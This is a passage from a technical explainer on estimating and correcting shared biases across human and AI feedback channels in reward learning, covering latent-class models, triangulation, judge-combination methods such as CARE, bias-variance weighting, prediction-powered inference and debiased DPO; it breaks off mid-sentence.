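Three channels give only three correlations, which are just enough to estimate three accuracies. A shared error adds a fourth unknown, so the model is not identified, meaning that different values of the unknowns predict exactly the same data. All three rows below reproduce the correlations of 0.64, 0.30 and 0.40.

| Correlation between the errors of ratings and comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
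|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Demonstrations are the worst channel in the top row but by far the best in the bottom row, where ratings and comparisons agree mainly because they share a bias. Collecting more feedback would make the three correlations more precise, but it wouldn't help the developer choose between the rows.

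A fourth channel adds three more correlations but only one more accuracy. This leaves some data for checking the assumption of independence. If all four channels have independent errors, then

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23},$$

because each product contains all four accuracies. Suppose the developer adds critiques, coded as scores, with an accuracy of 0.7 and independent errors. The correlation between ratings and comparisons times the correlation between demonstrations and critiques is $0.64 \times 0.35 = 0.224$. Both other products are 0.168. Something is wrong, but the product that is too large includes two pairs of channels, and either pair could be responsible. The developer could explain the data equally well by assuming that ratings and comparisons have independent errors while the errors of demonstrations and critiques have a correlation of 0.12. Ratings and comparisons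 would again get the inflated accuracies of 0.69 and 0.92.

So the developer has to use knowledge from outside the correlations, such as the error profiles. The same annotators usually supply ratings and comparisons, and they seem to like long answers in both. A shared error is therefore more plausible between ratings and comparisons than between demonstrations and critiques, but the profiles don't show how large it is.

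### Latent-class models for yes-or-no labels

Many labels are categories rather than numbers. For example, an annotator may mark whether an answer contains an invented source, much as a medical test indicates whether a patient has a disease. A latent-class model treats the true condition as unobserved and estimates the error rates of several tests from their pattern of agreement.

The classic design comes from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). Two tests on the same people have four possible combinations of results. Since their proportions add up to 1, only three are free to vary. There are five unknowns: the share of people with the disease, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test. Hui and Walter therefore use two populations with different shares of disease. If the tests have the same error rates in both, there are six free proportions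 and six unknowns, so the equations have a solution.

They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. An estimated 2.7 per cent of the school district group and 71.7 per cent of the sanatorium group had the disease. The estimated false-negative rates were 3.4 per cent for Mantoux and 3.1 per cent for Tine. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture found rates of 3.0 and 3.3 per cent, so the method estimated false-negative rates well.

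Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test". Their own example used two skin tests, and the comparison with confirmed patients checked only the false negatives. If some healthy people's skin reacts to both tests, the model will tend to count them as diseased. The design also leaves no data for checking the fit, because it has exactly as many unknowns as free proportions.

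A developer could use the same design by having human annotators and an AI judge both mark invented sources in answers from an old and a new model. The annotators would have to be equally good at spotting invented sources in both models' answers. If the new model writes more fluently and its inventions are harder to notice, the error is differential and the method fails. The developer also has to assume that the annotators and the judge are right more often than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with the labels "invented" and "genuine" swapped.

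With three tests, one population is enough, since there are seven free proportions and seven unknowns. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance (2007)* derives formulas for this case and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" without independence. Researchers must justify their assumptions partly with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

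A common check for shared errors can flag the wrong pair of tests. Researchers fit a model that assumes independent errors, then look for pairs of tests that agree more than the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this procedure in 504 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. They simulated four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people with the disease. A standard plot of unexplained correlations flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12 per cent of the datasets and tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, in 65 per cent.

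One of their examples shows why. All four tests were right 90 per cent of the time. Independent tests with this accuracy agree on 82 per cent of people, but shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87 per cent. The model nearly matched this figure by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2 and underestimating that of tests 3 and 4. It then predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on 79 per cent of people. They agreed on 82 per cent, so the plot flagged tests 3 and 4 instead of tests 1 and 2.

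Across all settings, the model typically overestimated by 9 percentage points the share of disease cases that tests 1 and 2 detected. Its 95 per cent intervals for those shares contained the true value about 18 per cent of the time. More data made the error more misleading, and in samples of 5,000 the intervals contained the true value only 5 per cent of the time.

The procedure did work in some settings where the independent tests (3 and 4) were much more accurate than the tests that shared errors (1 and 2). Tests 3 and 4 then agreed with each other more than tests 1 and 2 did, and the model fitted their agreement first. With feedback, the independent channels may well be the less accurate ones. If ratings and comparisons share a bias, the channels without it are likely to be demonstrations or critiques, which are scarcer and harder to turn into scores.

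Modelling the shared errors explicitly may not solve the problem. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that estimates can be biased if the model assumes the wrong pattern of dependence, and that with few tests the wrong pattern may fit the data as well as the right one. Most feedback systems have fewer than ten channels, and *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

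### What a partial reference restores

A few expert judgements provide information that agreement between channels does not. Suppose experts score some of the answers with an accuracy of 0.9, and their errors are unrelated to those of the other channels. Their scores then correlate at 0.54 with ratings, 0.72 with comparisons and 0.45 with demonstrations. The developer can apply the method of triads to ratings, demonstrations and experts, leaving comparisons out. This gives an accuracy of $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.54 / 0.45} = 0.6$ for ratings. Replacing ratings with comparisons gives an accuracy of $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.72 / 0.45} = 0.8$ for comparisons. Both estimates are correct.

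If their errors were independent, ratings and comparisons would have a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Their actual correlation is 0.64, so the remaining 0.16 comes from shared errors. This calculation works even if the experts make errors, provided they don't share the annotators' bias. The developer also has to assume that demonstrations share no errors with ratings or comparisons.

The sample needs to be fairly large. With 100 expert scores, the correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.08, and the calculation combines several such correlations. Nutrition researchers recommended studies of 2,000 to 3,000 people for an extension of the method that uses two biomarkers.

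For yes-or-no tests, Albert and Dodd proposed a similar compromise in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). Doctors verify the true condition of some patients, and the model uses both verified and unverified patients, which makes it easier to choose between patterns of dependence. The NIH research summary *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern. But these results concern a gold standard, whereas an expert's opinion of a chatbot answer contains errors.

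A sensible model still gives the experts error rates instead of treating them as the truth. The developer then checks how much the results change if experts and annotators share some errors. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, assuming independence between imperfect tests caused bias when the tests shared errors, but was much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard.

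### Sources with unrelated biases

Epidemiologists also try to avoid shared errors when they choose their sources. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from several approaches that address the same question but whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. Researchers should say which way each approach is likely to err, and ideally some of the biases should point in opposite directions. If the results still agree, bias is less likely to explain them.

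One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Studies mostly of people of European origin linked breastfeeding to a lower body mass index. Family circumstances could explain this, because more affluent and educated mothers in those populations breastfeed more. The link was absent in a group of low- and middle-income countries where more affluent mothers breastfed about as much as others, or less. A trial with about 17,000 mothers in Belarus substantially increased breastfeeding but found no effect on the children's body mass at age 6 or 11.

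Lawlor and colleagues also checked whether breastfeeding was linked to pigeons getting into the family's home, which it could not plausibly affect. This kind of check is called a negative control. Breastfed children were less likely to have had pigeons in the house, and this link was as strong as the one with obesity. The obvious explanation is that both links reflect family circumstances.

A developer could use a negative control to test for length bias. Suppose two answers of different lengths cite the same genuine source, and annotators judge how accurate the citation is. If they judge it more accurate in the longer answer, that is evidence of bias, because the citation is identical. Collecting these judgments through both ratings and comparisons would show whether the two channels share the bias. This is an argument by analogy with epidemiology, and the bias might be larger or smaller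 for citations than for overall quality.

Several analyses of one dataset do not count as triangulation. Lawlor and colleagues point out that different statistical methods can all reproduce the same bias in the data. Training a reward model and running DPO on the same comparisons therefore provides only one source of evidence. Even separate datasets can share a bias. A trial of a cholesterol drug and a study of genes that act on the same biological pathway may both go wrong if that pathway affects the heart other than through cholesterol. Ratings and comparisons may likewise share a bias if they come from the same annotators under the same instructions.

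Feedback channels also need to address the same question. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, people's demonstrations showed how they drove, while their stated preferences showed how they wanted to be driven. A developer who treats the difference as random error in measuring the true reward is combining answers to different questions.

When two sources are biased in opposite directions, their estimates can bound the true value. Suppose comparisons put a long answer ahead by 0.5 units of reward and probably overstate its lead, while demonstrations by hurried support agents put it behind by 0.2 and probably understate its value. If both guesses about direction are right, the true difference lies between −0.2 and 0.5, but there is no particular reason to think it is the average, 0.15. Lawlor and colleagues likewise warn against simple pooling, which assumes that every source is unbiased.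 If the demonstrations had also put the long answer ahead, the developer could be more confident that it is better.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches in advance so that they complement one another. For feedback, this means choosing the next channel so that its errors have different causes from those of the existing channels. A developer who has ratings and comparisons and worries that length biases them would learn more from checking whether customers complain again than from asking the same annotators for a third kind of judgement.

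A weak channel with independent errors can add more information than a stronger one that repeats existing errors. Suppose comparisons have an accuracy of 0.8, and so explain 64 per cent of the variation in the true reward. Adding ratings with an accuracy of 0.7, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with those of the comparisons, raises this to 66 per cent. Adding demonstrations instead, with an accuracy of only 0.5 but independent errors, raises it to 68 per cent.

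But an independent channel with an accuracy of 0.1 would raise the figure to only 64.1 per cent, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. It also matters why a channel is weak. More demonstrations will reduce the effect of random slips but not the bias from a poor interface, which can do harm even if the channel is independent. Agreement data usually can't establish independence, so the case for giving a weak channel more weight has to come from how people produced the feedback, or from a reference.

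### Shared errors among AI judges

Researchers have tested methods for shared errors mainly on AI judges, because a developer can have many models score the same answers cheaply. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the same calculation as for raters who work in groups, the ten are worth $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. In up to 28 per cent of the study's comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

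Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher average correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items (5.1 per cent), and their unanimous votes gave no sign of the error. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Using a different kind of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated. Possible reasons include reading the scoring guide too literally and avoiding top marks, but the data were not enough to tell these explanations apart. Some of the apparent errors may also come from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

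### CARE: separating quality from a shared bias

CARE is a method for combining judges that share biases, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, published in March 2026. The model includes true quality and one or more confounders, meaning unobserved influences such as length or style that affect several judges at once. In simplified form, judge $j$ gives the score

$$J_j = a_j Q + b_j C + e_j,$$

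where $Q$ is quality, $C$ is a confounder, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the judge's sensitivity to each. Pairs of judges may also have some extra dependence in their errors $e_j$.

The method has one version for numerical scores and another for labels and preferences. The version for scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, for links between particular pairs, and a simple pattern across many judges, which contains the effects of quality and the confounders. By default, it treats the strongest of these effects as quality and weights the judges by their connection to it.

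CARE-Tensor, the version for labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once quality and the confounder are known. It then uses patterns across all three groups, not just pairs. Like the method of triads, it needs three independent views, but it allows a confounder that affects every group.

The method relies on strong assumptions. If length explains more of the judges' shared variation than quality does, the default rule will label length as quality. This could happen with real feedback, since length appeared to matter almost twice as much as quality in the lawyers' comparisons. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default rule might fail, so the method sometimes still needs a reference.

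The proof for CARE-SVD also assumes that the judges' links to quality and to a confounder are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying each judge's two links together gives products that sum to zero across the judges. If every judge responds positively to quality, the confounder must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A preference for length that all the judges share violates this condition. The proof allows small violations, but it doesn't cover a strong shared preference.

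The results come from 12 public benchmarks, with 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges. On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than the four alternatives. The largest reported reduction, 26.8 per cent, was relative to majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset, but majority voting is a poor way to combine numbers. The reduction relative to the best alternative on the same dataset was 8 per cent.

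On the six datasets with labels or preferences, one version of CARE was the most accurate in five. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, CARE-Tensor was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the best alternative. Accuracy depended heavily on the version. On SHP, another preference dataset, CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method at 70 per cent, while CARE-SVD was the least accurate at 54 per cent, below a simple majority vote at 63 per cent.

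Zhao, Shin and colleagues also tested known biases directly. Adding a fake citation to answers without changing their content moved the combined score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale with a plain average and by 0.23 with CARE-SVD. Adding emojis or formatting moved it by 0.51 and 0.38 points. CARE-SVD therefore reduced the influence of these features by about a quarter. In a test with worthless answers, the majority of judges accepted a lone semicolon as correct 44 per cent of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. The majority accepted the word "Solution" on its own 56 per cent of the time, and CARE-Tensor accepted it 37 per cent of the time.

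### Estimating the bias in the reference

CARE has no way to represent a reference that shares the judges' bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposed an estimator for this problem in September 2026. It needs at least two judges and two reference measurements. In the notation of the earlier examples, the judges' scores $M_j$ and the references $T_k$ follow

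$$M_j = R + c + e_j, \qquad T_k = R + \lambda_k c + u_k,$$

where $c$ is the bias that all the judges share, and $\lambda_k$ is the fraction of it that reference $k$ also has. The remaining errors $e_j$ and $u_k$ are independent.

Let $K$ be the covariance between two judges, $G_1$ and $G_2$ the covariances between a judge and each reference, and $P$ the covariance between the references. Then

$$\text{var}(R) = \frac{K P - G_1 G_2}{K + P - G_1 - G_2}.$$

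Suppose the data give $K = 1.8$, $G_1 = 1.2$, $G_2 = 1.4$ and $P = 1.1$. The variance of the true reward is $(1.98 - 1.68)/(2.9 - 2.6) = 1$. Subtracting it from $K$ leaves 0.8 for the shared bias. The first reference has a quarter of the judges' bias, since $(G_1 - 1)/0.8 = 0.25$, and the second has half, since $(G_2 - 1)/0.8 = 0.5$. A developer who wrongly trusted the first reference completely would estimate the variance of the reward as 1.2 and the second reference's share of the bias as a third.

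If a reference fully shares the judges' bias, it is effectively another judge, and the formula's denominator becomes zero. A more serious limitation is that the model requires all judges to respond to quality with the same strength as one another, and likewise to the shared bias. Every pair of judges must then have the same covariance, which Sunkavalli uses as a pre-test.

Both real panels that Sunkavalli examined failed the test. The first was three people who rated the coherence of 431 stories from 1 to 5. Their measure of unequal covariances was 0.59, above the threshold of 0.25. One person gave the top mark to 62 per cent of the stories, while another gave the bottom mark to 41 per cent. The second panel was six AI judges from six providers, which scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. Their measure was 0.18, above the threshold of 0.06.

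If a developer ignores the pre-test, even a clean reference can look badly contaminated. For the AI panel, Sunkavalli constructed three references whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared bias, and the estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. Rescaling the judges lowered the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but this required knowing the true quality of the answers, and the panel still failed the pre-test. The estimator works in simulations that satisfy its assumptions, but nobody has yet found a real panel that satisfies them.

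Passing the pre-test would not be sufficient either. If judges and references all have the same bias to the same degree, the model treats it as quality, and the covariances cannot reveal it. If all the judges use the same prompt, the prompt may also cause errors that look like the shared bias $c$ but do not affect the references, which can make a contaminated reference look clean. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on such a panel.

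### From AI judges to human feedback

The correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges can't be used to estimate the correlation between the errors in a team's ratings and the errors in its comparisons, because people and language models acquire their habits in different ways.

CARE is also a poor fit for four feedback channels. Four channels provide only six correlations, which is too few to estimate the eight sensitivities in a model where each channel responds to quality and to one shared bias. A developer could instead treat each annotator as a judge, provided at least a dozen annotators score the same few hundred answers. This could reveal biases that vary between annotators, such as a liking for formal language, but is less likely to reveal a bias that nearly all of them share. The benchmarks do not settle whether it would, because they mostly treat human verdicts as the truth. Any bias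 common to the people who gave those verdicts would count as quality.

Reference bias is harder to estimate. Annotators normally work from the same instructions, the human equivalent of a shared prompt. Their ratings usually have only a few levels, as do many expert scores. Sunkavalli shows that if every score has only a few levels, the data cannot determine the reference's bias, however many references there are. The same data can fit a correlation of 0.3 or 0.8. At least three references with finely graded scores would solve this in principle. But when Sunkavalli simulated such references with errors and rating habits taken from the three human raters, the estimated correlation between a clean reference and the shared bias averaged 0.37.

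For people, it is therefore more practical to measure a suspected shared error directly. A developer who suspects that length affects both ratings and comparisons can pad a random sample of answers without improving them, then collect new ratings and comparisons. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length raises both sets of scores by 0.4 standard deviations. If length is unrelated to quality in the main data, it contributes $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ to the correlation between ratings and comparisons. Subtracting this from 0.64 gives 0.48, and the method of triads again produces the correct accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The calculation also assumes that length does not affect the demonstrations and that ratings and comparisons share no other error. This correction follows from the model, but researchers have not tested it on reward learning, and it can remove only the biases that the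 developer thought to look for.

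## Set the weights by trading bias against variance

A channel usually keeps some bias even after correction, so its weight has to balance that bias against the noise of a smaller, more trusted source. A short formula gives the best balance if the developer knows roughly how large the bias is, but the bias is hard to estimate.

### The best weight for 1,000 ratings and 25 experts

In the opening example, 1,000 ratings were on average 0.3 too high, and 25 expert judgements had no bias. Let $b$ be the bias of the ratings, and let $v_r$ and $v_e$ be the variances of the ratings' average and the experts' average. If the experts get weight $w$ and the ratings get the rest, the mean squared error is

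$$E(w) = w^2 v_e + (1-w)^2\,(b^2 + v_r).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{b^2 + v_r}{b^2 + v_r + v_e} = \frac{0.09 + 0.001}{0.09 + 0.001 + 0.04} = 0.69.$$

This is the inverse-variance weight, except that it adds the squared bias to the ratings' variance. The error falls to 0.028, compared with 0.04 for the experts alone and 0.087 for pooling all the scores.

Each expert judgement has a variance of 1, so 36 expert judgements alone would give an error of 0.028. The 1,000 ratings are therefore worth 11 more expert judgements on top of the 25. A million ratings would also be worth about 11, because no number of ratings can be worth more than $1/0.09$ expert judgements. With 100 experts instead of 25, the best weight on the experts rises to 0.90, and the ratings reduce the error only from 0.010 to 0.009.

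This formula is for a developer who has some idea of the size of the bias but not its direction, or who has already corrected the ratings and does not know how much bias remains. Here $b^2$ is the average squared bias that the developer expects. In the less common case where the developer knows that the ratings are exactly 0.3 too high, they can subtract 0.3 and do not need the formula.

### Estimating the bias uses up most of the gain

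The obvious way to estimate $b$ is to subtract the experts' average from the ratings' average. The variance of this difference is $0.04 + 0.001$, so its standard error is 0.20, which is two thirds of the bias. An estimate one standard error too low would be 0.1, which would give the experts a weight of 0.22 and raise the error to 0.058. An estimate one standard error too high would be 0.5, which would give them a weight of 0.86 and raise the error only to 0.031. When the bias is uncertain, it is therefore safer to give the experts too much weight than too little.

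Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that when the two sources are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the quantity the developer wanted. They study a simple rule that replaces $b^2$ with the squared difference between the two averages. The table applies this rule to the example, assuming normally distributed errors and known variances. Using the experts alone gives an error of 0.040 in every row.

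| True bias of the ratings | Best weight on experts | Error if the bias is known | Error with the estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

At a bias of 0.3, combining the sources no longer helps. The gain disappears at about 0.29, which Oberst and colleagues call the bias threshold. Above it, the developer would do better to ignore the ratings. The loss is largest for medium-sized biases, which are big enough to do damage but too small to detect reliably. For independent sources, Oberst and colleagues prove that the rule's error is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased source, however large the bias. They also show that, at least when estimating a single quantity, no rule can beat the unbiased source at every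 level of bias.

Testing for bias first does not avoid the problem. Suppose the developer pools the scores unless the two averages differ significantly at the 5 per cent level. With a true bias of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.20, the test misses the bias about two thirds of the time, and the ratings then get nearly all the weight. In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, a rule of this kind had a lower bias threshold than the simple rule in every setting.

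Evidence about the bias from outside the 25 judgements helps. A validation sample of 400 answers gives a standard error of 0.05, as calculated earlier, and a developer who scores many types of answer can learn how large the bias usually is. Suppose there are 50 types, each with 1,000 ratings and 25 expert judgements, and the biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average squared difference between ratings and experts, minus 0.041, estimates the average squared bias as 0.09 with a standard error of 0.026. Changing that estimate by one standard error in either direction now moves the weight only to 0.62 or 0.75. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) develops this idea for medical and social studies, and derives an estimate of the total squared error that does not require knowing the true values. The gain applies to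 the total over all the types, so the estimate for any particular type can still get worse.

### Several channels at once

With more than two channels, the single squared bias becomes a matrix. Let $\Sigma$ contain the variances and covariances of the channels' random errors, and let $b_i$ be the bias of channel $i$. Define

$$A_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + E[b_i b_j].$$

The diagonal of $A$ contains each channel's variance plus its expected squared bias. The other entries are positive for two channels that tend to err in the same direction and negative for two that tend to err in opposite directions. If the weights have to add up to one, the best ones are

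$$w = \frac{A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top} A^{-1} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the resulting error is $1/(\mathbf{1}^{\top} A^{-1}\mathbf{1})$.

Suppose the developer adds 1,000 comparisons, converted to the same scale as the ratings. Their typical bias is also 0.3, and because both channels favour long answers, the two biases have a correlation of 0.8. The off-diagonal entry is then $0.8 \times 0.09 = 0.072$. The formula gives the experts 67 per cent of the weight and the other two channels 16 per cent each. The error is 0.027, barely lower than the 0.028 without the comparisons.

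A developer who assumed the two biases were unrelated would give the experts only 53 per cent of the weight and expect an error of 0.021. The real error would be 0.029, so adding the second channel would make the estimate worse.

If the two biases had a correlation of −0.8 instead, they would mostly cancel. The experts' weight would fall to 19 per cent and the error to 0.008. This supports choosing sources with opposite biases, but the benefit depends heavily on being right about the directions. If the developer used these weights and the biases pointed the same way, the error would be 0.055, which is worse than using the experts alone.

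The formula can also produce negative weights. If two channels have biases of exactly 0.3 and 0.2, weights of −2 and 3 respectively make the biases cancel. However, any error in the estimate of the second bias is then tripled in the result. Unless the biases are known very precisely, it is sensible to require every weight to be at least zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

The calculations so far treat the experts' average and the ratings' average as separate estimates. If raters and experts score some of the same answers, the developer can do better by using the ratings to predict what the experts would have said. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in two steps. It first calculates the estimate from the abundant labels, then subtracts the error of those labels on the trusted subset. For an average, with $N$ ratings $M_j$ and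 a random sample of $n$ other answers that have both a rating and an expert score $T_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (M_i - T_i).$$

If every rating is 0.3 too high, both terms are 0.3 too high and the bias cancels. This works for a bias of any size, and the developer does not need to know its cause. Only unpredictable disagreement between raters and experts limits the accuracy.

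Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across answers, and raters and experts each add independent noise with a variance of 0.5. With 100 expert scores alone, the variance of the estimated average is $1.5/100 = 0.015$. Using the formula to add 10,000 ratings reduces it to 0.0102. An improved version called PPI++ multiplies both rating terms by the same number $\lambda$, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.66, which lowers the variance to 0.0084. The ratings then reduce the variance as much as almost 80 more expert scores would.

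No number of further ratings would do much better. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the expert scores, $\sigma_f^2$ the variance of the ratings and $C$ the covariance between the two. The part of the experts' variance that the ratings cannot predict is

$$S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2} = 1.5 - \frac{1}{1.5} = 0.83,$$

and the variance of the estimate cannot fall below $S/n = 0.0083$. In the example with 1,000 ratings and 25 experts, all the scores were independent, so $C$ is zero and this method could not improve on the experts alone.

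*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPI++ can do worse than the trusted labels alone in small samples, because the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from those same labels. In very large samples it never does worse, whatever the quality of the cheap labels. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between cheap and trusted labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of trusted labels. That threshold is 0.10 with 100 trusted labels and 0.21 with 25. The correlation in the example is 0.67, which is well above it, but ratings of something that raters can hardly judge, such as whether a legal citation is genuine, might fall below it.

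Social scientists use a related method, design-based supervised learning, when a language model labels their texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes it as a correction for regressions whose trusted labels come from a sample with known selection probabilities. A stratified validation sample like the one described earlier meets that condition. The simplest alternative is to run the regression on the trusted labels alone, weighting each by the inverse of its selection probability. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that this gives valid results but wastes the information in the other labels.

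### Debiased DPO

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, February 2026, revised December 2026) applies the same subtraction to training a language model. The paper traces the idea of correcting a prediction with measured errors to survey statistics in the 1970s.

Their starting point is DPO, with two sources of verdicts. An AI judge supplies verdicts $\hat z_j$ on $N$ pairs of answers. People supply verdicts $z_i$ on $n$ other pairs, and the judge gives its verdict $\hat z_i$ on those too. If $\ell(\pi; z)$ is the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with verdict $z$, the debiased loss is

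$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\pi; \hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi; \hat z_i) - \ell(\pi; z_i)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the judge's verdicts. The second estimates how far those verdicts shift the loss and removes the shift. In the earlier example of a short, correct answer and a long, worse one, suppose the judge prefers the long answer 62 per cent of the time and careful people prefer it 27 per cent of the time. The correction subtracts the 35-point difference, which restores the short answer's lead of 1 unit. With only 25 human verdicts, the corrected 27 per cent would have a standard error of about 13 points.

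Unlike the corrected losses described earlier, debiased DPO does not need the judge's error rates, which may differ between kinds of answer. It does require that the human-labelled pairs represent the pairs that the judge labels, and the **reweighting** $w_i$ is there for cases where they do not. People may have compared answers from an older model, for example. Each pair then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{H}}(y_1)} \times \frac{p_{\text{AI}}(y_2)}{p_{\text{H}}(y_2)},$$

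where $p_{\text{AI}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{H}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the sources of the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers would write $y$. If the new source is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times. When the probabilities are unknown, Xia and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell pairs from the two sources apart. The weights can adjust the mix of answers, but they can't supply verdicts on a kind of answer that the old source never wrote.

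Xia and colleagues tested three tasks and built a different bias into the AI judge for each. The judge agreed with the trusted verdicts on 63 to 67 per cent of pairs. A fifth of the training pairs had trusted verdicts. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text. The last column is for a model trained entirely on trusted verdicts.

| Task | Judge's bias | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All trusted |
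|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | First answer, in close cases | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Text the judge would itself be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29 and 55 per cent of the gap, with the smallest share for the bias toward length. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the confidence intervals of about 1 to 2 points leave out the variation between training runs. Removing the reweighting lowered debiased DPO's score on summaries only from 74.6 to 74.0 per cent.

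A second method by Xia and colleagues, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, had less consistent results. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6 to 69.8 per cent when the judge was the model that had supplied the trusted verdicts, but lowered it from 67.7 to 67.0 per cent with a different model as judge.

### The same correction for image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use nearly the same loss to train image generators. They also show what it does to individual labels. A pair that only the AI judge has labelled keeps the judge's verdict $\hat z$. A pair with a human verdict $z$ gets the target

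$$\hat z + \frac{n + N}{n}\,(z - \hat z).$$

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the difference between the person's verdict and the judge's is multiplied by 4. Where the two agree, the target is unchanged. Where the judge chose the second image (0) and the person chose the first (1), the target becomes 4, far outside the normal range of 0 to 1. Each human verdict that contradicts the judge has to represent similar mistakes on pairs that nobody checked, so the correction is noisy when human labels are few, and a careless human verdict does more harm than in ordinary training.

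The experiments used 1,250 human verdicts and 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. In a blind test on about 800 pairs of images, people preferred the debiased model to one trained on the same labels without correction in 54.1 per cent of decided cases. The figure was 57.3 per cent for visual quality and 53.4 per cent for following the prompt, though the second result was not significant. A model trained on 5,000 human verdicts beat the debiased one overall, winning 54.0 per cent of the time. According to automatic scores, the correction helped more on a dataset where the AI judge agreed with people 83 per cent of the time than on one where it agreed 93 per cent of the time. This is what one would expect if the correction works by removing bias.

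The correction helped least when the image model supplied the extra labels itself. Pham and colleagues explain that a judge fitted to the trusted labels will reproduce them, so its errors on that subset look smaller than its errors elsewhere. A developer who calibrates a channel on a validation sample should therefore measure the remaining bias on different answers.

### ABC-Align accepts some bias

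All these corrections keep the estimate unbiased and so cannot get below $S/n$. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, published in September 2026, argue that this restriction is too expensive when human labels are scarce. Their method works on gradients. A gradient is the change to a model's parameters that a batch of feedback calls for, and training consists of many small steps based on such gradients. At each step the method combines three of them:

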